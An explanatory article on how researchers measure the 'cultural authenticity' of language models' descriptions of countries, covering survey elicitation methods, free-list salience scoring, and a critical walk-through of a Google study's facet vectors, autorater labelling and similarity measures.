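# Cultural authenticity: how language models' descriptions of a culture compare with what its own people expect

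## What does it mean for a model to describe a culture authentically?

Cultural authenticity is how closely a language model's description of a culture matches what the people of that culture consider important and true to life. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Researchers adopted the term because a description can be correct in every detail and still seem to the people it describes like an outsider's view, and tests of factual knowledge do not detect this.

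*Cultural Authenticity* (Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, gives the example of someone going to a football match who asks a chatbot what food they can get there. People in the United States might say hot dogs and nachos, while people in Japan might say gyoza (dumplings) and yakisoba (fried noodles). A good answer depends on where the match is, and anyone grading the answers has to decide what "good" means. There are at least four possible definitions, and a model can do well by one and badly by another.

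Factual accuracy is the easiest to test. Whether Japanese stadiums sell yakisoba, for example, has a definite answer, so a test-maker can turn it into a multiple-choice question that a computer marks. It is less clear how informative the scores are. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) built a test from the cultural sources of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria, and compared the multiple-choice scores with human ratings of the models' answers. The models' fluency and cultural knowledge differed sharply. Asking the questions in Igbo mainly lowered the ratings for language and for its appropriate use, and it improved the knowledge scores of only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

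Diversity concerns how much a model's answers vary. If a user names no country and the model writes about hot dogs every time, each answer is true of some place, but the set is lopsided. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, collected 280 travel recommendations from applications built on a language model. No city in central, western or eastern Africa appeared, and London accounted for every mention of northern Europe. They call this erasure by omission, and distinguish it from erasure by simplification, in which a model presents only one side of a place. When they had a model describe 50 cities, eight of the ten cities whose descriptions focused most on culture were Western, and nine of the ten whose descriptions focused least on it were African or Asian.

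A third kind of test concerns values. The researcher gives the model questions from an opinion survey, such as the World Values Survey, and checks whether its answers resemble those of a country's population. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats this agreement as one part of a broader "cultural awareness", which includes working out from the context whether culture matters to a task. Culture matters when the question is about stadium food, for example, but hardly at all in arithmetic. A model could match Japanese opinion on family and religion very closely and still be wrong about what people eat at a Japanese stadium.

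Authenticity also depends on how much weight a description gives to each thing it mentions. Suppose a model answers the question about Japan with forty foods, all of them really on sale, and lists yakisoba thirty-eighth. The answer is accurate and broad, but a Japanese reader might still find it strange, because no one who goes to matches would answer that way.

### Where a model's picture of a country comes from

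Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, which changes its tone and what it will or won't write.

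The word-prediction stage of training does not distinguish a sentence about Lagos written by a resident from one written by a weekend visitor. Common sentences influence the model more than rare ones, whoever wrote them. This matters because the supply of text is so uneven. Pawar and colleagues, who reviewed more than 300 papers, say models are trained mostly on Western-centric data and therefore reflect a Western perspective.

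When a model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so one prompt can produce many different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. Small changes in the wording of a request also change the answer. A single reply is therefore poor evidence of how a model describes a country. Van Liemt and colleagues wrote 85 versions of a request for information about a country or its culture and sampled each version five times, at temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 425 answers per country from each model.

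### The definition, and whose culture it refers to

One formal definition of authenticity is the degree to which a model represents the facets of a culture in accordance with the importance users see in them. A facet is a broad part of a culture, such as cuisine, architecture or values. To measure importance, the researchers used answers to an open survey question, in which people in nine countries described what they considered most important in their own culture, and calculated each facet's share of the answers. Communication, for instance, made up 10 per cent of what French respondents mentioned. A model's account of France would be authentic in this respect if communication also made up about 10 per cent of the facets in it.

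This measure is narrower than the everyday meaning of authenticity, and narrower than the football example that introduces it. Hot dogs and yakisoba both count as cuisine, so a model that gets the food at Japanese stadiums wrong receives the same credit for mentioning food as one that gets it right. The measure captures whether a description focuses on the things people care about. Authenticity also depends on whether the details seem right to someone from the culture, so a person from that culture, called a native rater, has to read the text.

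The definition rests on what van Liemt and colleagues call representational agency, the idea that the members of a community, not outsiders, get to say what their identity consists of. Whoever writes a factual test or a values survey decides what matters about a culture, while an open question leaves more of that decision to the respondents. Representational agency is a political idea as much as a technical one, and it requires deciding who belongs to the community. The paper is rather loose about this. It refers at different points to native populations, citizens, residents and users, and an immigrant or an emigrant belongs to some of those groups but not others.

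Researchers nearly always define "the community" as a country, mostly for practical reasons. They need a list of groups that covers the world and means roughly the same thing everywhere, and few such lists exist. Qadri and colleagues, who used cities for their own study, point out that different parts of the world record ethnicity differently, if at all. Survey firms also recruit by country, and earlier results are reported by country, so researchers have a reason to keep using countries. Van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that national boundaries are a simplification, since region and religion also shape a person's culture, and critics think this is a more serious problem than the word "simplification" suggests.

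### Ideas borrowed from sociology and anthropology

Long before language models existed, people suspected that outsiders misunderstand the cultures they look at, and most of this field's vocabulary comes from research on tourists.

The sociologist John Urry introduced the "tourist gaze" in his 1990 book *The Tourist Gaze*. The third edition (Urry and Larsen, 2011) describes it as a learned way of looking, in which tourists notice whatever differs from their everyday lives and read it as a sign of something larger. When they see two people kissing in Paris, for example, they see "timeless romantic Paris". Guidebooks, photographs, travel programmes and blogs teach people what to look for, and tourists' own pictures then teach the next visitors. Sometimes one sign comes to represent a whole culture to audiences around the world. *Globalising the Tourist Gaze* (Urry, 2001) gives Maori and Hawaiian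 dance as examples.

Van Liemt and colleagues suggest that the errors their models share may amount to a tourist gaze, an appealing idea given how much travel writing the web contains. The label fits only in part, because they report that the models cover every facet of a culture evenly, as an encyclopaedia would, whereas Urry's tourist fixes on a few striking things and ignores the rest. Urry and Larsen also insist that there is no single tourist gaze. What looks out of the ordinary depends on what the viewer is used to, so an outsider's picture of a culture depends on who the outsider is. Urry mentions, for example, theme parks in Asia that display Western culture for Asian visitors to marvel at.

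The terms "front stage" and "back stage" come from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In *Staged Authenticity*, MacCannell (1973) describes the front as where hosts meet guests, such as a parlour or reception office, and the back as where hosts prepare and relax, such as a kitchen or boiler room. He observed that tourists long to get into the back because they associate it with intimacy and truth, and that places that depend on tourism build a back for them to enter. He called the result staged authenticity. Similarly, a passage about a grandmother's kitchen may feel more like inside knowledge than one about a cathedral, yet be just as much a stock description.

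In the Google study, the models stay on a culture's front stage. It is doubtful that the survey respondents show the back stage, because a person who answers a stranger's questionnaire about their culture is also performing. Some of the answers look like a performance. One French respondent listed bread, wine, cheese, the beret, the sailor's top and a moustache for the men, a list that could have come from a tourist board. The survey shows how people choose to present their culture, not how they live in private. That is still worth knowing, and it is arguably what representational agency requires.

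The political part of the argument comes from the literary scholar Edward Said. His *Orientalism* (1978) argued that European scholars, novelists and officials had built up a picture of "the Orient" that served those who ruled there and in which its inhabitants seldom spoke for themselves. The worry is that language models repeat such pictures on a far larger scale while appearing neutral. Anthropologists also came to examine their own descriptions of other people, as in the collection *Writing Culture* (Clifford and Marcus, 1986), which opens with an essay entitled "Partial Truths".

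Anthropology also supplies the most exact terms for the contrast between insiders and outsiders, *emic* and *etic*. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, trace them to the linguist Kenneth Pike, who derived them from "phonemic" and "phonetic" in the 1950s. Phonetics covers all the sounds of human speech, while phonemics covers the differences that matter to speakers of one language. English speakers hear "rip" and "lip" as different words, but they hear "great" as the same word whether a Scot or a Londoner pronounces the "r". Pike extended the distinction to behaviour in general. An etic description uses categories that the researcher devised in advance to compare many cultures, and an emic one uses the distinctions that members of a single culture draw.

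The two can contradict each other. Marvin Harris, an anthropologist who championed the etic side, studied farmers in southern India who told him that they fed male and female calves alike. Male calves died significantly more often, and Harris concluded that the farmers, who had no use for the males and whose religion forbade slaughter, were starving them. A model that reported his conclusion might be accurate, yet the farmers would not recognise themselves in its description. An authentic description, in the sense used here, would match the farmers' account even if that account were wrong, so authenticity should not be treated as a substitute for accuracy.

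In Pike's terms, the nine-country method is partly emic and partly etic. The survey answers are emic, since people wrote whatever they liked. The researchers then sorted those answers into eleven facets, which are etic because they were adapted from an existing academic taxonomy. Someone in Japan who writes about visiting family graves may think of it as a religious duty, or simply as something one does in August, rather than as a "social practice". Pike would have added that the researchers' categories are themselves the emic view of a community of scholars.

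### Does "authentic" freeze a culture?

Many anthropologists distrust the word "authenticity". *Laying Claim to Authenticity* (Theodossopoulos, 2013) reports general agreement among them that there are no single, bounded, self-contained cultures, and so no fixed original to check a description against. Some traditions that look ancient are recent. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called these "invented" and showed how European states used them to claim a long past. If cultures constantly change, an authenticity score seems to reward a model for describing a people as they were, or as they like to imagine they were.

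Authenticity is hard to define partly because the word has several meanings. Urry and Larsen recount that the anthropologist Edward Bruner found four of them at New Salem, a reconstruction of the Illinois village where Abraham Lincoln once lived. A building there could be authentic because it looks suitably old, because it looks as it would have in the 1830s, because it really dates from the 1830s, or because the body in charge of the site has approved it. The measure used for language models is closest to the last of these, with survey respondents giving the approval. It doesn't depend on origins or age. If young Koreans name a skyscraper as the heart of their culture, it counts as authentic, and if they name something else in ten years, the standard changes accordingly.

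I think this reply to the charge of essentialism works, but only if readers treat the scores as a record of what particular people expected at a particular time.

 

The paper's term for its survey data, "ground truth", counts against that reading. Theodossopoulos reaches a similar position from anthropology. He proposes that scholars study people's ideas of the authentic, including the rigid ones, and stop using authenticity as their own yardstick. He also notes that debunking has drawbacks. Maori critics took academic talk of "invented" traditions as an attack on their identity and on rights they had fought for.

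Present expectations are also an unstable standard, because a judgement of authenticity can depend on what the judge believes about the author. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), judges compared two versions of a passage in Cockney, the dialect of working-class London, one written by a person and the other by a language model. Language models acting as judges preferred the machine's version in 9 of 39 trials when the labels were correct, and in 35 of 39 when the labels were swapped. Human judges' preferences also shifted, by about 12 percentage points.

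## How do researchers find out what people expect?

Few people have a ready-made list of what matters in their culture. They make one when asked, and what they include depends partly on how they are asked. Social scientists use the word elicitation for any method of getting people to state what they expect, from a questionnaire to a workshop. The method matters because researchers judge models against people's answers.

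### Open questions and closed lists

People answer an open question in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list to choose from. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, shows how much this can change the result. After the 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Among voters given five options, 58 per cent chose the economy and only 8 per cent gave an answer that was not listed, although they were free to do so. Among those given no options, 35 per cent named the economy and 43 per cent gave an answer that was not among the five.

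A closed list makes countries easy to compare, since everyone chooses from the same options. But it misses anything its designers left out. Researchers would be unlikely to list a grumbling tone of voice as an important part of French culture, yet one French respondent to the Google survey named it, in an answer that van Liemt and colleagues quote.

Open questions avoid this problem, but they make it hard to tell why people leave something out. *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions* found that respondents left foods out of open answers about what they ate, but reported them when they had a list. Some had probably forgotten a food, and others weren't sure it counted. So a Mexican respondent who doesn't mention her family may still consider it important. She may have thought it too obvious to mention, or not have thought of it as "culture". Open questions also take more effort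 to answer, and more people skip them, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*.

Someone also has to sort the answers to open questions into categories before counting them, so the researcher's own idea of culture still affects the results. Pollsters often ask an open question in a pilot, then use the most common answers to build a list of choices for the main survey.

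### Free listing

For about half a century, anthropologists have used a more structured kind of open question called free listing. A researcher asks people to name everything they can think of in a category, such as fruits or plants that treat intestinal worms, and writes the answers down in order. The order matters because people tend to start with whatever comes to mind most easily. The things they name early also tend to appear on other people's lists, as *Gods are watching and so what?* notes. That study used free listing in 15 cultures to find out what people thought angered a local god.

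Researchers usually score such lists with Smith's salience, which Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) explain in *AnthroTools*. An item at rank *r* in a list of length *L* scores (*L* − *r* + 1)/*L*, so the first item scores 1 and the last scores 1/*L*. An item that a person leaves out scores 0. The item's salience for the group, known as Smith's S, is its average score over all respondents, including the zeros.

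Suppose three people in Japan list what matters most in their culture. Person A writes temples, food, festivals, manners. Person B writes food, temples. Person C writes manners, food, temples.

| Item | Person A | Person B | Person C | Smith's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Temples | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Manners | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Festivals | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

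Food is second on A's list of four, so it scores (4 − 2 + 1)/4, or 0.75. It scores 1 on B's list and 0.67 on C's, and the average of the three is 0.81. All three people mention both food and temples, so a simple count would rank the two equally. Food ranks higher on Smith's S because nobody placed it lower than second.

With this formula, the length of a list affects the scores. The second item scores 0.5 on a list of two but 0.9 on a list of ten. The scores on a list of *L* items add up to (*L* + 1)/2, so people who give longer lists influence the result more. Asking everyone for the same number of items would remove the difference, but people with less to say would then have to pad their lists.

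Most free-list studies also report each score as a single figure, without indicating how much chance might have affected it. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, recommend resampling. The researcher draws a new sample at random from the actual respondents, some of whom may be picked more than once, recalculates the scores, and repeats this many times. In the example above, a sample with A twice and C once would put temples ahead of food, by 0.78 to 0.72, so three lists are too few to show which of the two topics matters more.

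Researchers who compare free lists across cultures again face the problem of categories. For *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, researchers sorted parents' answers into 27 categories. A second person sorted a tenth of the answers and agreed in 85 per cent of cases. Sorting also creates repeats within a list. If someone lists a shrine and then a temple, and both become "religious buildings", the category appears twice, and researchers usually keep only the first mention.

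The nine-country comparison asked a similar-looking question but did not use free listing. Van Liemt and colleagues did not ask respondents for a complete list, and they counted how often each facet came up, regardless of order. Many of the answers they print name a single thing, such as "accents" from a Brazilian or the temple of Borobudur from an Indonesian, so there was often no order to analyze.

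### Short answers to everyday questions

Some details that make a description seem true to life are too ordinary for anyone to list. Few people would name the snacks that small children eat as an important part of their culture, but they would notice a mistake about them in a story. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected this kind of knowledge by asking about it directly. People from each of 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers turned these into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and asked people to answer them in 13 languages.

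The respondents were native speakers from the place they were asked about and, except for those from North Korea, had lived there for more than half their lives. Most surveys are much less strict about who counts as a member of a culture. Usually five people answered each question, and each could give up to three answers. On average, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five, so even for a simple topic like school snacks, there is often no single national answer to compare a model's answer with.

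When a model answered in its own words, Myung and colleagues counted the answer right if it matched anything any of the five people had said, so they accepted minority habits. When the model chose from four options, they counted only the most popular answer as right, which treats the majority's habit as the culture. The wrong options came from other countries' answers to the same question.

The two formats can produce very different scores for the same model. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the dataset to 33 language-culture pairs and invited other teams to test their systems on it. On the new questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 per cent with answer options and 59.5 per cent without. Part of the gap arises because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The rest may have more to do with the scoring, since the best team combined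 the newer GPT-5.2 with a search for local information and also averaged 59.5 per cent. The automatic scoring accepted only answers whose words matched those on file, ignoring differences such as accents and word endings. When one team had Persian speakers mark its answers instead, the score rose by 18 percentage points. The organisers were strict because two answers can be close in meaning and still describe different habits, such as having a croissant or having cake for breakfast.

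BLEnD measures what people consider usual, not what they consider important. Its questions also suit some places better than others. On average, each question drew nearly two "I don't know" answers in northern Nigeria, against 0.4 in South Korea. Myung and colleagues removed questions that could apply to only one country so that they could compare countries, but this also removed some of what is most particular to each. For the extension, Ousidhoum and colleagues mostly translated the existing questions, so Irish and Basque speakers could answer a question about children's snacks but not decide whether it was worth asking. Five people, sometimes from the same locality, also can't represent a country.

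### Focus groups and prompt-writing workshops

A questionnaire collects answers but seldom the reasons for them. In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among a handful of people and can ask what they mean. If one person says a description of a wedding feels wrong, the moderator can find out whether the problem is the food, the order of events or the way the bride's mother speaks. Other members may disagree, which helps researchers see where a supposedly shared expectation is not shared. Researchers have used focus groups in this way to study stories about India.

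The same features also cause the drawbacks. A confident speaker can lead the rest, and people may keep unpopular views to themselves. Pew Research Center notes that people are more inclined to give socially acceptable answers when an interviewer is present, and in a focus group, other people from the participant's own culture are listening too. The groups are also too small to show what share of a country holds a view. Pollsters mainly use them early on, to learn how people think about a subject and whether they understand the questions.

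Researchers have also held workshops in which South Asian participants wrote their own prompts for a model, looked at the results and explained what they would change. Such workshops can reveal expectations that a questionnaire would miss, because people often can't say what they take for granted until they see something that violates it. Someone who asks for a picture of a family meal may not think to mention that everyone should be sitting on the floor.

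A workshop is still a poor guide to how much each expectation matters overall. Participants react to the mistakes of one particular model, so expectations that the model already meets may never come up. The results also depend on what participants think to request and how well they write prompts, and a later model may make different mistakes. Researchers need surveys to get a standard that covers many countries and allows comparison between them.

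### The 13-country survey

The answers used in the nine-country comparison come from a larger survey by Google. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*. They questioned 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. The countries were France, Germany and Italy in Europe; the United States, Mexico and Brazil in the Americas; Nigeria and Cameroon in Africa; and India, Indonesia, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates in Asia.

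No established questionnaire on the subject existed, so the researchers wrote one in English. Four specialists reviewed it, and the team then tested a revised version on 287 people. The final survey had 24 questions. The paper analyses eight of them, including questions about what "culture" means, what matters most in the respondent's own culture, and what generative AI should never depict.

In most countries, respondents answered in the main language: Portuguese in Brazil, Spanish in Mexico, Arabic in the Emirates, and French in France and Cameroon. The researchers chose English for India and Nigeria because both countries have so many languages. This kept the survey manageable, but it excluded everyone who speaks only Hindi, Tamil, Hausa or Yoruba, and those people may well see their culture differently from compatriots who are comfortable in English.

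The researchers aimed for at least 300 people per country, half men and half women, spread evenly over five age bands. They then weighted the answers, counting some people's more heavily than others' to correct for imbalances. A first round of weights matched each sample to its country's population. A second round was supposed to give each country influence in proportion to its size.

The headline figures probably don't include the second round. The best-known result is that 48 per cent of respondents chose "religion or tradition" as important to their culture. The paper reports that 2,729 people chose it, which is 48 per cent of the 5,629 respondents when each is counted equally. India has nearly half the combined population of the 13 countries, and 57 per cent of Indian respondents chose religion or tradition, so weighting by population would raise the overall figure to roughly 54 per cent.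 The order of the top answers matters more than the exact number, and 48 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of people in these countries who hold the view.

### Two questions, two pictures of culture

The 48 per cent comes from a closed question in which respondents chose three of 19 "social identities" that they considered important when thinking about culture. Religion or tradition was the most common choice, followed by family (39 per cent), nationality (36), ethnicity or tribe (34) and education (29). Answers varied widely between countries. In Italy 60 per cent chose education, in Japan 53 per cent chose the area where they live, and in Indonesia 74 per cent chose ethnicity or tribe. Van Liemt and colleagues write that religion or tradition was among the top three everywhere, but in their figures it ranks fourth in South Korea, tied with education and just behind family,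 ethnicity and area.

The option "religion or tradition" also combines two things that many people would separate. A Japanese atheist who visits a shrine every New Year could tick it because of the tradition. Pew Research Center advises against questions that ask about two things at once, because nobody can tell which one an answer refers to.

The survey's open question, which asked people what they considered most important in their culture, drew very different answers. People named the Brandenburg Gate, the Eiffel Tower, Bulguksa temple in South Korea and the Lobe waterfalls in Cameroon. They also named dishes, such as feijoada (a Brazilian bean stew) and harees (a dish of wheat and meat) in the Emirates. Nigerians mentioned textiles, masquerades and the New Yam festival. Van Liemt and colleagues later sorted the answers from nine countries into facets. On average across these countries,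 architecture and physical spaces made up 45 per cent of the mentions, customs 14 per cent, cuisine 7 per cent and religious rituals only 3 per cent.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The closed list contained kinds of identity, such as gender, caste and occupation, and had no entry for food, buildings or art. The open question asked for things, and many of the things people named were religious. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya, which counts as architecture in the analysis although it is one of the most politically and religiously charged buildings in India. So religion is more prominent in the open answers than the figure of 3 per cent suggests.

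Neither result is a complete answer to what people value. A developer who relied on the closed list would have a model write mainly about faith, family and nation, while relying on the open question would lead it to write mainly about landmarks. The nine-country comparison uses only the open question.

### Did the wording steer people towards landmarks?

The open question asked people to think about their own culture and name the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" that mattered most to them. Van Liemt and colleagues value it because it let people answer without preset categories. But the question does contain categories, and the first, "artifacts", suggests man-made objects like those in museums, so a reader may well think of a palace before respect for the elderly.

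Research on examples in survey questions gives some reason to suspect an effect. In the study of eating habits, people reported eating more when the question mentioned common foods as examples than when it mentioned rare ones, and they were less likely to leave out the foods it mentioned. The researchers concluded that people base their answers on the few members of a category that come to mind, and that examples affect which ones do. *Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions* uses the term "focusing hypothesis" for the idea that people tend to report the examples themselves. This evidence applies only by analogy, because "artifacts" is a broad category and not an example like "rice".

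An earlier question in the same survey allows a rough check. Before any mention of artifacts, respondents explained in their own words what they understood by "culture". According to van Liemt and colleagues, they mentioned social practices and customs most often. A Nigerian called culture "the total way of life of a group of people", and a South Korean described it as a mixture of thoughts, attitudes and behaviour. Buildings do not dominate these answers as they do the later ones. The comparison is imperfect because defining a word is a different task from saying what matters in one's own culture. A person asked for the most important thing in France might name the Eiffel Tower however the question began.

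The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. The paper describes the closed list of identities before the open question. If respondents saw them in that order, they had just chosen religion or family from the list, and some may have felt no need to repeat it. Pew Research Center reports that people sometimes borrow ideas from earlier questions and sometimes avoid repeating what they have already said.

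Pollsters' standard test for the effect of wording is to give a random half of respondents one version of a question and the other half another. Any large difference between the halves must then come from the wording. Comparing the original question with "What matters most to you about your culture?" would show how much of the 45 per cent depends on the word "artifacts". Van Liemt and colleagues report no such test. Their question mentions artifacts first, so the large share for architecture may overstate how much people care about buildings.

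### Who answered

Participants had to be at least 18, live in the country and be able to complete the survey in its language. They did not have to be citizens or to have grown up there. This matters most in the Emirates, where the great majority of residents are foreigners. Asked what AI should never depict, one respondent there answered "Pyramids and Egyptian monuments". The respondent was probably an Egyptian living in the Emirates and thinking of Egypt. That is a valid answer to a question about "your culture", but the analysis counts it as a view from the Emirates.

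Cameroon has a simpler problem, which is that only 56 people answered there. A figure such as the 71 per cent who chose religion or tradition could easily be 12 percentage points too high or too low by chance. Van Liemt and colleagues attribute the small sample partly to Cameroon's smaller population, but this can't be the main reason, because the Emirates have far fewer inhabitants and supplied 533 respondents.

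Neither problem directly affects the nine-country comparison, because it leaves out both countries, along with Nigeria and the United States. The respondents' ages are a more serious worry. The researchers call the sample nationally representative, which means its make-up should match that of each country's adults. But according to their table, the Brazilian sample included nobody aged 35 to 44 and nobody over 54. Every Indonesian was either 18 to 24 or 35 to 44, and every Nigerian was under 35. Weighting can make the answers of a few older Brazilians count for more, but it can't correct for an age group with no respondents.

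The table may be wrong. The samples had several hundred people, but some of the percentages look as if they came from much smaller groups. The American figures of 55.2, 20.7, 20.7 and 3.4 per cent match 16, 6, 6 and 1 people out of 29. The Japanese figures fit a group of 15, and the Brazilian ones a group of five. Perhaps someone calculated them from a small part of the data, in which case the full samples could be much better balanced. The table has at least one definite error, because its percentages for Indonesian men and women add up to 110.

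The figures for France, Germany, Italy, Mexico and South Korea show a reasonable spread of ages, so the doubt about missing older people concerns Brazil, India, Indonesia and Japan, four of the nine countries whose answers serve as the standard for judging models. The survey also ran online, which the researchers acknowledge may favour people comfortable with technology. A count of respondents by age would show whether older people are missing from these four samples. If they are, the standard leaves out many of those who would remember how a festival or a funeral used to be done.

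## How are people's answers compared with a model's text?

A survey answer may be a single word, while a chatbot asked about the same country writes several paragraphs. To compare the two, van Liemt and colleagues made one list from what a country's respondents named and another from what a model wrote about that country. Each list contains eleven percentages, one for each facet of culture. The researchers then used standard formulas to measure how similar the lists are. They treated people's answers and models' replies slightly differently.

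### The eleven facets

Nearly all the facets come from a vocabulary of culture for testing AI systems. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) sets out this vocabulary as 13 topics in three groups: what people make (fashion, cuisine, architectural spaces, and performance and art), what people do (events, sports, and rituals and social practices), and what people know and believe (values, norms, beliefs, history, important figures and communication).

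Van Liemt and colleagues dropped history, merged values, norms and beliefs into one facet, and separated religious rituals from social practices, leaving eleven facets. They say they derived the facets from the survey answers, but the list draws much more on the earlier vocabulary. Dev and colleagues built that vocabulary from the categories in existing AI tests, with additions from a language model and the social sciences. They call it illustrative and do not claim it is complete.

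Any such list puts some things in odd places. Family has no facet of its own, so when a Brazilian named family, education and financial hardship, the answer went under values. Vesuvius went under architecture because that facet's full name is "Architecture/Physical Spaces", so the facet's large share in the survey includes natural landmarks as well as buildings. Religion is spread over at least four facets: a temple is architecture, a religious holiday is an event, a god is a belief, and worship is a ritual.

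### From survey answers to a Cultural Importance Vector

The researchers gave each survey answer to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, with instructions to classify it. A model that labels or scores text in place of a person is known as an autorater. When it put an answer under "Other", the researchers refined the instructions and ran it again. They published some of the answers, with the labels that the autorater assigned:

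| Country | Answer, in English | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The Colosseum, Vesuvius | Architecture/Physical Spaces |
| South Korea | Hanbok (traditional dress) | Fashion/Style |
| Indonesia | Islamic culture | Religious Rituals |
| France | Baguette, beret, snails | Cuisine; Fashion/Style |
| Germany | Christmas lights, the Hamburg Dom funfair, painting Easter eggs | Social Practices/Customs; Events |
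| Japan | Shrines, temples, visiting graves, New Year shrine visits, the Buddhist festivals of Obon and Higan | Architecture/Physical Spaces; Events; Social Practices/Customs; Values, Norms, Beliefs, Morality |

The labels are not always consistent. The phrase "Islamic culture" was labelled "Religious Rituals", but that label is not among the four given to the Japanese answer, which is almost entirely about Buddhist or Shinto observances. Some of the differences between countries could therefore come from the labelling.

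The researchers calculated each facet's share by dividing the number of times its label appeared in a country by the total number of labels there. In France, architecture received 35.7 per cent and cuisine 14.3 per cent. The eleven shares, listed in a fixed order, form the country's Cultural Importance Vector. By definition they add up to 100 per cent, but the published shares do so only with the leftover "Other" category, which ranges from 1 per cent in Indonesia to 5 per cent in India. Van Liemt and colleagues don't explain whether they rescaled the eleven shares to add up to 100 per cent without it.

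Each person's answer seems to have counted towards only one facet. In all nine countries, the percentages correspond to whole numbers of labels that add up to exactly the number of people surveyed. The French figures, for instance, match 182 labels for architecture, 73 for cuisine, 51 for communication and so on, for a total of 510, which is the number of people who took the survey there. The printed instructions to the autorater also ask for the one category that best describes the text. The published examples with several labels suggest that an answer could count towards more than one facet, but perhaps they come from a separate run.

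Each person's answer gets only one label, so an answer that names several kinds of thing is counted under just one of them. In their report on the survey, van Liemt and colleagues quote a Mexican respondent who named the Latin American Tower, the Angel of Independence, the arches of Querétaro and the festivities of the Day of the Dead. That answer most likely counts as architecture, so its mention of the Day of the Dead would not be counted in the Mexican total.

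### What the accuracy check covered

The team checked 258 of the labelled answers by hand and found that 97 per cent of the assigned labels were correct, a measure called precision. Recall is the share of applicable labels that were assigned. If the autorater gives the answer about the baguette, the beret and the snails only the label "Cuisine", its precision is 100 per cent because that label is correct, but its recall is 50 per cent because it missed fashion.

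The check could not detect labels that the autorater had failed to assign, because each checker looked only at the labels already on an answer and marked one as inaccurate if it did not reflect what the respondent had named. If each answer received only one label, the method also missed something whenever a respondent named more than one kind of thing. To measure recall, the team would have had to label a sample of answers themselves, without seeing the autorater's choices, and then compare the two sets of labels.

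The 97 per cent figure also combines all the countries. If the answers were spread evenly, each country would have about 29, too few to show whether the labelling worked equally well in Japanese and in French. The checkers relied on Google Translate and web searches for languages that nobody on the team spoke well.

### From prompts to a Cultural Representation Vector

To get the models' descriptions, van Liemt and colleagues adapted the five prompts that Qadri and colleagues had used for cities, replacing the city with a country. One is "Can you describe Japan?", and another asks for a few paragraphs about Japan's culture. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, rewrite each prompt in eight grammatical forms, such as a command, a question or a passive sentence, with one version of each form for a user who wants information and another for a user who wants to create content.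 That made 16 variations plus the original for each of the five prompts, or 85 templates in all.

The templates vary more in wording than in content. Most ask for a description of the country in general, and only 18 of the 85 mention culture. Sixteen templates ask the model to tell the user "everything". A few hardly ask for a description. For example, a sensible reply to "How is information about Japan gathered?" might discuss censuses and satellites.

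Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku each gave five replies per template. That came to 425 replies per country from each model, and 11,475 in total. It isn't clear which languages the researchers used. They write that they varied the prompts "in each language" but print only English ones, and 425 replies are only enough for one language per country.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the autorater, then read each reply from all three models, including its own, and listed the facets mentioned. Qadri and colleagues had given the equivalent task to people. Three raters marked the themes in each description of a city, and a theme counted if at least two raters marked it.

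A reply scores 1 for each facet it mentions and 0 for the rest. The researchers added up each facet's scores over the 425 replies and divided by the total for all facets. Suppose a model writes only three replies about Italy. All three mention architecture, two mention cuisine and one mentions values. That makes six mentions, so architecture gets 50 per cent, cuisine 33 per cent and values 17 per cent. These percentages make up the model's Cultural Representation Vector for Italy.

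This count doesn't measure how much a reply emphasises each facet. A passing remark about ice cream counts as much as four paragraphs on the Colosseum, a limitation that van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge. Since a facet can score only once per reply, a model that mentioned all eleven facets in every reply would give each a 9.1 per cent share, even if it wrote mostly about architecture.

### Three measures of similarity

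The researchers compared the two vectors in three ways. Mean squared error is the easiest to interpret. It squares the difference between the people's share and the model's share for each facet, then averages the squares. Zero means a perfect match, and large gaps count for much more than small ones.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The calculation multiplies the two shares for each facet, adds up the products, and divides the total by both vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Two vectors with the same proportions score 1. Because shares are never negative, the score can't fall below 0.

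Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each vector's average from its entries. It therefore measures whether the facets that are above average for people are also above average for the model. The score ranges from 1, when the two vectors rise and fall together exactly, to −1, when one rises exactly as the other falls.

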